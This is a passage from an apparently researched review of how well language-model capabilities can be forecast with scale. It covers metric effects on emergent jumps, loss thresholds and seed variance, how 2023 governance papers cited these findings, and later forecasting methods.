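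The distinction matters because people care about accuracy, and their formula turns a small error in forecasting p into a large error in forecasting accuracy, even though p changes smoothly. A forecaster who expects p to be 0.90 on a five-token answer predicts 59% accuracy, but if p turns out to be 0.80, accuracy is 33%. On a 50-token answer, roughly the length of a short piece of code, accuracy is 61% if p is 0.99 and only 22% if p is 0.97.

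The forecaster also has to estimate p for the tokens in question, which can't be read off a scaling law for general text. On the three-digit additions, the implied loss per digit fell more than twentyfold between the 6.7- and 175-billion-parameter models. The loss on general text should fall by about a fifth over the same range, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

Evidence that the scoring caused a jump therefore doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted it, and BIG-bench's modified arithmetic task showed that evidence of a real jump doesn't rule out prediction. For forecasting, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend metrics that change gradually, or much larger test sets where only exact answers count.

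### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues avoided the gaps between model sizes by training their own models and testing them repeatedly along the way. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. The researchers saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and ran it on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted scores against training loss, the results from all three models fell along much the same curve. A small model trained long enough to match a larger one's loss performed about as well.

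Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. These included factual questions scored by exact match and several multiple-choice tests scored by accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring does not always produce a jump. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Two of these were sets of exam questions, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. The other two were GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and its Chinese translation.

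Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks that improved late were harder. The question format probably doesn't explain the delay, because scores on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice questions and solved examples in the prompt, much like MMLU, rose from the start.

To check the scoring, the researchers replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. The threshold remained under both metrics, after accounting for the Brier score of a model that guesses. This is the clearest evidence that a threshold can persist when the metric changes. The researchers did not rescore the word problems, which require a chain of correct steps and are where the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues should matter most.

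The curves also rose less abruptly than those from 2022. After crossing the threshold, models improved gradually as the loss fell. Someone with only a few widely spaced models could easily have mistaken this delayed but steady improvement for a jump.

The delay would still have misled a forecaster. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. All of these models stayed close to chance on the four late benchmarks, so extrapolating from their scores would have predicted no improvement.

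Du and colleagues combine the threshold with a scaling law. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters is

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, it appears once N exceeds N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). A developer who knew η could therefore calculate the size at which the ability should appear, before training a model that large. The difficulty is finding η without first seeing a model cross it. The figure of 2.2 won't transfer to another laboratory, because the loss also depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

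Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues, which found two models that predicted text equally well but performed very differently on later tasks after a change in the kind of text.

### Different results from the same recipe

Developers usually train a large model only once. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on some tasks the seed determines whether scores appear to jump as models get larger. The researchers trained many small models that differed only in their seeds and tested them on longer problems than those in training, such as additions with more digits. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups, one high and one low. By choosing among the seeds,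 the researchers could plot either a sudden jump or a smooth rise.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 5%, and that the chance of success rises by equal steps over five model sizes:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One run at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
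| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average rises evenly, but a developer with one run at each size sees a jump between the third and fourth. The jump is real for that series of models. Another developer using the same recipe might see it one size earlier or later.

According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained 200 to 250 models at each size. Both the chance of success and the average accuracy of the successful runs rose smoothly. The researchers also retrained parts of two small Qwen language models, each with 80 seeds, on mixtures of news text and exam questions. The results still fell into separate groups when measured by loss, a continuous metric, so the scoring had not created the groups.

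If large models behave the same way, the best possible forecast of some abilities is a probability. Developers could test this only by repeating large training runs many times, which would be extremely expensive. The addition models were small and did one artificial task, and the Qwen models started from the same trained model, with only their final layers reset. Neither experiment shows how much luck contributed to the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM.

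Berti and colleagues also report a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts. Learning changed abruptly with model size and with the proportion of biographies, and the change also appeared in the loss. A developer could have caused this jump by raising the proportion of biographies, without enlarging the model.

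### Changes inside the model before the score moves

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that the dispute over curves cannot establish whether an ability is emergent. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a system reorganises so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. Engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict its flow, for instance, without following each molecule. The change need not be sudden. To show emergence by this standard, researchers would have to find a new organisation inside the model, not just a jump in its score. This definition is sensible, but a forecast that missed a sudden change would be wrong whether or not the change counted as emergent.

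In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on ten tasks with known solution methods, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of the tasks, the loss of the best models barely improved or fell slowly over a wide range of training compute, then dropped steeply. Loss falls with every small gain in the probability of the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these drops. The drops also contradict the p^L argument's starting assumption that the loss on a task must fall smoothly.

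Naidu and colleagues then looked for the intermediate values that a standard method would compute, such as the carries in an addition. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a value from the model's internal activity. The probes could detect some of the values while the loss was still nearly flat. The researchers call these "quiet features" because they form before they make any noticeable difference to the output.

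The researchers erased these features to test whether the models used them. In a model that had mastered 16-bit addition, erasing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random feature of the same kind made almost no difference. Erasing a digit of the first number, however, had no effect on 16-bit addition but a large effect on 32-bit addition. Many quiet features faded after the loss dropped, perhaps because the models had found another way to represent the same information.

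These were small models trained on one kind of problem at a time, so their losses did not average over many skills as the loss on general text does. Still, the experiment suggests a way to predict a jump, by testing for the parts of an ability before the whole works. Naidu and colleagues could do this because they knew which intermediate values to look for, such as the carries in addition. There is no standard list of steps for understanding a metaphor or judging whether a claim is true.

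## How did governance papers of 2023 use these findings?

Between April and October 2023, several papers for lawmakers, officials and AI companies cited the sudden jumps of 2022, and some also cited the tasks on which larger models did worse. The papers used these findings to argue that a developer cannot be sure what a new model will be able to do, and on that basis recommended how companies should train, test and release models.

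In these papers, words such as "unpredictable" and "unexpected" cover three separate claims. The first is that nobody can forecast a model's abilities before it is trained. The second is that developers can test a finished model and still miss some of its abilities. The third is that people can add to a model's abilities after its release by finding better prompts, training it further or connecting it to other software.

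Suppose a company releases a model and later learns that it can break into computer systems. Smaller models' scores may have shown no sign of this ability, which would be a failure of forecasting. Or the model may have had the ability all along, but the testers never gave it a suitable prompt. It may also have gained the ability only when a customer connected it to a program that runs code, in which case the company's forecast and tests may both have been correct for the model on its own.

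### Buying a "mystery box"

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, April 2023) summarised the evidence on these models for scholars, campaigners and lawmakers outside the field. Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, presented his eight claims as views that many of the models' developers held.

Bowman's first two claims are that models become predictably more capable as developers spend more on them, and that important specific behaviours appear unpredictably. Ganguli and colleagues had drawn the same contrast a year earlier. For the second claim, Bowman cites their paper and the survey of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues, and he reproduces charts based on the survey's data. He writes that a laboratory that pays for a larger model is therefore "buying a mystery box", because it can count on valuable new capabilities but can't say with confidence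 which ones it will get or what precautions they will require.

Some of his wording is stronger than the data support. Beneath a chart of BIG-bench tasks, he writes that the mixture of rising, flat and falling curves makes confident extrapolation impossible. The mixture makes it unsafe to assume that a new task will follow any particular pattern. But people who labelled the tasks by hand found smooth improvement on 58 of 210, and their labels give no reason to think that forecasts for those 58 would have failed.

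Bowman writes that a model often fails at a task while a new one, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. Those multiples are partly a result of developers choosing to train models that were far apart in scale.

He also cites a different kind of evidence, a forecasting competition that began in summer 2021. Experienced forecasters, who had access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores that language models would reach on two tests in each of the next four years. After one year, the actual scores were already well above the forecast for 2024. The forecasters had to guess how much developers would spend and how fast methods would improve, as well as how a model of a given size would perform. Their error is a reason for caution about forecasts of when models will reach a given score, but it doesn't show that scores jump with scale.

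Inverse scaling is a small part of Bowman's paper. He had helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize, and he cites one of its tasks, Modus Tollens, as an example of models' trouble with negation. He sees few grounds for predicting whether or when developers will overcome such weaknesses. Results released five months before his paper showed that PaLM had already started to recover on this task.

Bowman infers from this that developers have little influence over which abilities their models acquire. His example is GPT-4, which could write programs, as OpenAI had probably hoped. At first it could apparently also teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, an ability OpenAI then worked to remove. However, an unwanted ability is not necessarily surprising, and Bowman cites no forecast that GPT-4 contradicted. He concludes that AI development will probably require increasingly strict standards of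 safety, security and oversight.

### Forecasting as a safety measure

A month later, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) used the same findings to advise developers in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. To guard against harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, they proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. They listed nine abilities to look for in a model, including deception, cyberattacks, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of itself.

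Shevlane and colleagues first use the 2022 findings as a reason for such tests. They cite Ganguli and colleagues for the claim that AI systems tend to show "new and hard-to-forecast capabilities", including unintended harmful ones. They cite Wei and colleagues' survey for the claim that new capabilities are "often unforeseen by their developers".

Neither source fully supports these words. Ganguli and colleagues measured two harms, toxic text and biased predictions of reoffending, and neither appeared abruptly. The survey's evidence consists of test scores, and no one can tell from them what the developers of GPT-3 or PaLM had expected.

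Shevlane and colleagues still recommend forecasting as a step in deciding whether to begin a large training run. The developer first tests weaker models, both earlier ones and small experimental versions of the planned one, and uses the results to try to forecast how the planned model will perform. It also looks for unwanted changes that come with scale, an analysis they call "inverse scaling" after the Inverse Scaling Prize. The developer then includes the findings in a written risk assessment.

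Once training has started, the developer repeats the dangerous-capability tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, it can delay or pause the run, study the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues advise companies not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, because such promises would make it harder to stop. They suggest that a risky run could eventually require approval from a regulator or an outside auditor.

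They explain how the 2022 results affect this plan only in a later list of limitations. Again citing Ganguli and colleagues, they write that some abilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes the analysis of small models "much harder". They add that other abilities show U-shaped scaling, citing the experiments on PaLM. U-shaped scaling is a particular problem for their method because a developer who saw a dangerous ability decline across several small models might be wrongly reassured. This passage is more careful than their introduction because it treats forecasting as difficult rather than impossible.

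Tests on small models can't reveal abilities that only larger models have. Testing during training partly makes up for this, because a developer that tests each time training compute doubles can discover a new ability soon after it appears. But these tests come too late to help decide whether to begin the run. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, a partly trained model with that ability already exists, and someone could steal it.

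Shevlane and colleagues also want tests to cover a wide range of difficulty and ideally to produce a numerical score, so that researchers can track a model's progress towards a dangerous level. Easier tests could reveal progress that a hard test scored by exact answers would miss.

### The Unexpected Capabilities Problem

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments should regulate the most capable models. Seven of the 24 authors had also worked on the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent judgements. Individual authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

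"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It argues that such models are hard to regulate for three reasons. Safeguards against misuse are unreliable. Models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. And dangerous abilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", which the paper calls the Unexpected Capabilities Problem.

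"Frontier AI Regulation" uses a chart from Wei and colleagues' survey as its main evidence for sudden change. It says that overall performance has tended to improve smoothly with scale, but that specific abilities can improve quite suddenly. It adds that researchers have repeatedly observed this in several models, with abilities as varied as "modular arithmetic", unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. "Modular arithmetic" (calculation with remainders) is apparently a slip for BIG-bench's modified arithmetic task.

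The sentence cites the survey, two online posts by its lead author Jason Wei, and Bowman's paper, which relies on the survey's data. These four citations therefore amount to a single body of evidence.

In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues add that models get worse at some tasks with scale, and that further scaling has reversed some of these declines. They support the second claim with OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which is weaker evidence about scale than the PaLM results. They give these reversals little weight, although a trend that changes direction is at least as much of a problem for forecasters as a jump.

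Anderljung and colleagues discuss under the same heading both abilities that developers miss in testing and abilities added later. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding prompts that get better results from a model than its developer expected. Users also find new failures. Years after GPT-3's release, one discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Customers can add abilities by training a model further on their own data or connecting it to calculators and search engines. All of this would be true even if every BIG-bench score had risen smoothly with scale.

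Anderljung and colleagues argue that rules for particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure, would not be enough, because a general-purpose model might have a dangerous ability that somebody outside those sectors could use. They therefore want oversight to begin during development and continue after release.

### A reply to the argument about metrics

In April 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring created most of the jumps. Anderljung and colleagues reply in an appendix that this analysis does not "comprehensively" disprove emergence.

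The first reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. People judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes, and an answer to a math problem by whether it is exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that the best metric depends on what people want, so there is little disagreement. This is a reason to care about a jump in accuracy, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could have predicted the jump.

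A forecaster might try to predict accuracy from a measure that improves gradually. Anderljung and colleagues object that the forecaster often can't know beforehand which measure to track, and that different choices lead to different forecasts. For example, they ask whether a wrong answer is less wrong when it is numerically close to the right one or when it results from a single mistaken operation.

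The correct answer to 600 divided by 20 is 30. One model guesses 31, while another multiplies instead of dividing and answers 12,000. The guess is much closer numerically, but the model that multiplied may be closer to success because it has only one step to correct.

This is a good objection to measures that rank wrong answers, but it is weaker against the loss on the correct answer. A forecaster can calculate that loss from just the probability the model gives to 30, without deciding which mistakes are worse. Forecasters can also compare measures by testing them on existing models. Even so, Wei and colleagues had found that loss curves gave no straightforward way to predict where scores would rise. In mid-2023, Anderljung and colleagues had reason to regard the problem as unsolved, and they called for more research on it.

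### Rules for models that nobody can forecast

A regulator needs to know before training which models the rules will cover. In another appendix, Anderljung and colleagues write that no rigorous method exists for determining in advance whether a planned model will be dangerous. They consider using training compute instead, with an example threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 40 times what Google used for the largest PaLM model. Because developers plan their compute carefully, they would know beforehand whether a model would exceed the threshold. Reaching it would have cost roughly $100 million or more at the time, so small developers would be exempt.

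Anderljung and colleagues recognise the weaknesses of this approach. As algorithms improve, developers get more capable models from the same compute, so the threshold might have to fall over time. Someone could also further train an openly released model that was just below the threshold. And a model can succeed at tasks that models trained with more compute fail, as PaLM's results on BIG-bench had shown.

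The paper also proposes stricter practices for future frontier models. Before training, developers should predict the finished model's capabilities, partly through experiments on small versions, and act on what they find, for example by starting training only once security has improved or by planning more frequent tests. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 94% agreed at least somewhat that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should assess the risks before training.

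Another proposal is to avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. Since nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting the increase in compute over the largest model "known to be safe", with an adjustment for better algorithms. For example, if the limit were a factor of four, the largest safe model had used 10²⁵ FLOP, and algorithms had since become twice as efficient, the next model could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would achieve as much as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have with the older algorithms.

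Smaller steps give developers more chances to notice a change, but they don't guarantee that each change will be small. GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition rose steeply between two models that differed in size by less than a factor of two and were trained on the same amount of text, so a fourfold limit on compute increases would have allowed that jump.

Anderljung and colleagues hope that forecasting will improve. They write that researchers may discover scaling laws for dangerous capabilities, which would let developers predict these capabilities from a planned model's data, algorithm and compute, and avoid creating them. They cite both rounds of the Inverse Scaling Prize as related work. The prize offers mixed support for this hope, since several of the trends it revealed reversed in larger models.

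### The British government's papers

The UK government (2023) published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, on 25 October and noted that it did not represent policy. Three of its eight outside reviewers had contributed to the earlier papers. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and Sara Hooker co-wrote the one by Anderljung and colleagues.

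The discussion paper reprints a chart from Wei and colleagues' survey. The government writes beside it that some capabilities showed no sign of improvement below a certain scale and then improved suddenly. However, Wei and colleagues had found that the loss improved on several tasks where the scores stayed flat. The government acknowledges that the interpretation of these examples is controversial, but writes that "in any case" nobody can reliably predict which specific new capabilities a model will gain from more compute and data.

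With those three words, the conclusion doesn't depend on the argument about metrics. That is reasonable, because a capability that improves smoothly can still be hard to forecast. But the conclusion then doesn't need the chart of sudden jumps either. The other support for it is the government's observation that many capabilities had surprised developers, who often learned of them from users after release. That observation combines failures to forecast capabilities with failures to test for them.

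In the paper's passage on current capabilities, the government writes that tests before release frequently miss what a model can do. It then lists ways to improve a model after release, including better prompts, tools, further training on high-quality data, software that guides a model through a task step by step, and cooperation between several AI systems. Many people could afford these improvements because they need little computing power. Overall, the paper recommends more research into the risks.

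An accompanying paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), draws on more than 50 experts and expresses more doubt about emergence. It gives addition, subtraction and multiplication as its example of a reported emergent ability. Some experts thought that apparently new abilities might come from following instructions in the prompt or from matching patterns in the training text. This objection does not concern metrics. The annex adds that an ability's origin may matter less if the ability proves reliable.

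The annex is less clear on forecasting. It concludes that detailed predictions will be difficult for as long as many experts interpret new abilities as emerging with scale, but a forecast's success depends on the models and the forecasting method, not on experts' interpretations. A more useful point is that companies may know more than outsiders about what their next models will do, so an ability that surprises officials may not surprise the developer. The annex offers five scenarios for 2030, rather than a single forecast, to help policymakers find proposals that would work in an uncertain future.

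### One example used for several claims

Four of these papers cite chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, mostly to support different claims. Bowman includes it among behaviours that emerge unpredictably, and later cites it as evidence that developers don't know everything their models can do when they release them. Shevlane and colleagues call it a case of "capability overhang", an ability that a model already has but researchers haven't noticed. Anderljung and colleagues and the UK government's discussion paper both list it among techniques for improving a model after release.

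Each description is partly right, because the benefit depended on scale, people discovered it only after GPT-3's release, and it let them do more with an unchanged model. One way to separate missed abilities from added ones is to ask whether the developer could have found the ability before release using only the model. By this test, the ability that the prompt revealed was missed, because OpenAI could have found the prompt with enough effort or luck. Abilities that required software written after GPT-3's release were added.

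*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, a research paper from August 2023, distinguishes predicting which abilities a model of a certain size and training corpus will develop from predicting every ability that language models could ever develop. The curves from 2022 concern the first, narrower question. The paper also says that if nobody can predict larger models' abilities, those models could acquire dangerous ones "without warning". It cites Schaeffer and colleagues for this, who had argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring.

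The 2022 results showed that extending a curve of past scores can give the wrong answer, so they are mainly relevant to forecasts made before a model is trained. They may not by themselves justify distrust of forecasts about dangerous capabilities, because other forecasting methods might work and the tests mostly covered harmless skills.

The scaling curves provide almost no evidence about missed abilities, because researchers can draw a curve only for a test they have already thought of. Individual cases provide better evidence, such as that of the players who got AI Dungeon to discuss any subject. The 2022 survey offers some evidence about abilities that people add later, since it describes the effects of instruction tuning and new prompts. Anderljung and colleagues had to rely mainly on newer work for evidence about tools such as search engines.

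Developers would need to watch what people added to a model even if they could perfectly forecast how it would perform on its own. Without a forecast, they would learn that a model was dangerous only after creating it, even if their tests were perfect.

| Document | Findings from 2022 that it cites | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman, April | Unpredictable skills (Ganguli and colleagues); sudden jumps (the survey of emergent abilities); trouble with negation (Inverse Scaling Prize) | Developers have little influence over which abilities appear, so standards will probably need to become stricter |
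| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Hard-to-forecast capabilities (Ganguli and colleagues); unforeseen ones (the survey); inverse scaling (the prize); U-shaped scaling (PaLM) | Forecast from weaker models despite the difficulty, and test during and after training |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Sudden jumps (the survey, Ganguli and colleagues); inverse scaling (the prize) | Regulate from development onwards, assess risks before training and avoid large jumps |
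| UK government, discussion paper, October | Sudden jumps (a chart from the survey) | Nobody can reliably predict specific new capabilities, and more research is necessary |
| UK government, Annex A, October | Reported emergence of arithmetic | Detailed prediction is difficult, so policymakers should plan for several scenarios |

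## How well have capabilities been forecast before training?

In March 2023, OpenAI published successful forecasts of GPT-4's loss and its performance on a set of programming problems. Seven months later, the UK government wrote that nobody could reliably predict specific new capabilities. Much smaller models could already solve the programming problems some of the time, so OpenAI had predicted how far an existing ability would improve, not when a new one would appear. Researchers have since attempted both kinds of forecast on other tasks, with mixed results.

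### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

A developer can't tune a run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error, so OpenAI worked on training methods that behaved predictably at every scale. To forecast GPT-4's loss, it trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and the loss approaches c, which more compute cannot reduce. OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from the run, and reports that the final loss closely matched the forecast.

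The other forecast used HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short programs in the Python language. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

In an invented example, three trial models use 1/100,000, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the planned compute, and the negative natural logs of their typical pass rates are 4.00, 3.20 and 2.56. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this value by 0.8. Three more tenfold increases reach the planned compute and lower the value to 1.31, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 27%, compared with 8% for the largest trial model.

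OpenAI's trial models for this forecast also used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company divided the problems into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

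OpenAI forecast the average of the logarithms of the pass rates, which differs from an ordinary benchmark score. If a model's pass rates on two problems are 81% and 1%, the ordinary average is 41%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 9%. Because zero has no logarithm, OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval as a whole, but gives no forecast of that figure.

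Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 because the company withheld the details of the model's training. Although performance on some tasks, such as Hindsight Neglect, was hard to predict, OpenAI planned to register forecasts of more abilities before future large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

A model that solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts will almost always score zero on an ordinary test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates by having a model answer the same question repeatedly until one or two answers were right. They divided the number of right answers by the number of attempts, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts per question. They then fitted a formula much like OpenAI's, using the number of parameters N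 instead of compute:

success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

To test it, they trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast how the 2.4-billion-parameter model would perform.

They tried two ways of fitting the formula. The simpler one fitted a single curve to the average success rate on a whole test. The other fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the forecasts, since easy questions improve earlier than hard ones. For questions that the small models almost never got right, it also used the loss on the correct answer. The errors below are percentages of the actual success rate:

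| Test | Actual success rate | Error with one curve per test | Error with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | +21.3% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19.3% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues highlight is the smallest of eight, and the others range from 1.7% to 21.3%. The extrapolation was also short, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.6 times as much training compute. All the success rates were below 6%, so the experiment can't show whether the formula would predict when a model becomes reliable enough to be useful.

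The Emoji Movie result is still relevant to the jumps of 2022 because this BIG-bench task, guessing a film's title from emoji, is one of the 14 on which scores first rose with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Hu and colleagues sampled many answers, which let them measure progress in models with less than a twentieth as many parameters and forecast performance at the next model size to within 20%.

Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success rates accelerated in a way the formula doesn't allow. The researchers could fit curves to these results afterwards but did not predict them. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.

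Hu and colleagues proved that needing several correct steps does not make progress on a task accelerate if each step follows the formula by itself. Overall progress is then fast at first, as the easy steps improve, and later slows because the hardest step limits it. They suggest instead that a model may contain two separate ways of solving a problem, and that the one that improves faster eventually takes over. A curve with two such components fitted the results better, but this is weak evidence because the curve has twice as many adjustable constants, and the researchers call their own test superficial. If the two-method explanation is right, forecasters could measure a small model's progress very precisely and still miss the method that a larger model will use.

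Repeated sampling also works only on tasks where a random guess is almost never right. Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides success rates of a fraction of a percent.

### Using loss to forecast a score

Forecasters can also work in two steps, predicting a model's loss from the training plan and then its score from the loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) tests this approach with a "ladder" of small models that differ in size and length of training. The researchers first estimated a planned model's loss on the task from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

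The target model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. When the ladder of smaller models used 3.2% of the target's compute, the forecast's error on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was 1.3%. When the ladder used only 0.1%, the error rose to about 12%. A forecast can therefore be good when the target uses about 30 times as much compute as the ladder, but poor when it uses 1,000 times as much, which is the gap over which OpenAI had forecast HumanEval results.

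The second step fails if none of the small models has started to improve on the task, as happened on MMLU with Du and colleagues' smaller models. Across their three main models, the correlation between loss and MMLU score was still −0.90, where −1 is a perfect straight line. A strong correlation among finished models therefore doesn't show that the weaker ones would have given a good forecast.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20%. It answers correctly if the most likely wrong option has 10%, and incorrectly if that option has 30%. To forecast a model's accuracy, one must therefore also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change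 on every question.

### How often the fits fail

Successful forecasts of a few tests don't show how most tests behave. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to results on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had argued that language models scale reliably. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks, including BIG-bench. In the simplest case, a score follows the formula

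y = a × exp(c × x) + b

where y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts a test text, and a, b and c are constants. A forecaster can fit this to weak models and extend it to stronger ones.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Unlike the entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize, these tasks were not chosen to produce such failures, so they are better evidence of how common the failures are.

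Lourie and colleagues judged how well a particular kind of curve described existing models. They did not make forecasts and measure the errors, so the figure does not mean that 61% of forecasts would be wrong. They also counted sudden S-shaped rises as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, although a forecaster with enough models near the start of the rise might manage it. Conversely, a curve that fits the models already tested could still fail for a larger one.

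Lourie and colleagues found that the text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between two training datasets. They compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama by their scores on CoQA, a question-answering test. The RedPajama models scored higher for a given loss on C4, which is web text, but the C4 models scored higher for a given loss on program code. There is no agreed way to choose the text for measuring loss, so two careful forecasters could start from the same models and disagree about which dataset to train on.

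Trends also depended on how the experiments were set up. Gadre and colleagues and another research group used ten of the same tasks, and Lourie and colleagues highlight three on which the two groups' results followed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose steadily in one group's experiments but changed direction in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while the other group tested a wider range of models and found that scores improved. A laboratory with only a few small models could easily see no trend and wrongly conclude that an ability does not change with scale.

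All of this evidence comes from two projects, which may share biases, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods of measuring and fitting might overcome the problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues narrowed down one of these problems in a 2025 study cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). They found that models with equal loss have equal ability if their training data is the same, even when they differ in size, design and how they divide text into tokens. This would explain why comparisons between C4 and RedPajama were so unstable, and it gives a laboratory a reason to keep its data fixed while it experiments.

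However, developers often change their data from one model to the next. Even with fixed data, a match in loss and score between two models doesn't show what score to expect at a loss that no model has reached. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls the overall record of forecasting task scores mixed. It adds that well-chosen metrics remove some irregularities but not all, and that errors accumulate over several stages of training and many tests.

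### Learning from other developers' models

Training a series of models of increasing size is expensive and adds only a few points to a curve. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 public models, which differ in their training data. They described each model by its scores on eight standard benchmarks, then reduced the eight scores to three numbers that preserved about 97% of the variation. The first number, a general measure of ability, accounted for nearly 80% of it. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

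For each task they wanted to forecast, they fitted an S-shaped curve that converted these three numbers into a score. They usually fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, then checked it on 30 stronger models.

The method worked on BIG-bench tasks such as word unscrambling and on tests of agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task. On each of two agent benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues set aside the top tenth of the models, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from weaker models. The programming score was important to the predictions on both benchmarks.

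These models already existed, so the researchers might have adjusted their method until it worked. To guard against this, they published their formulas in May 2024 and applied them four months later to 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the forecasts remained accurate.

Publishing the formulas in advance makes this one of the better tests of any forecasting method. But the forecasts relied on each new model's own benchmark results, which a developer would not have before training.

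### Bringing a jump forward by finetuning

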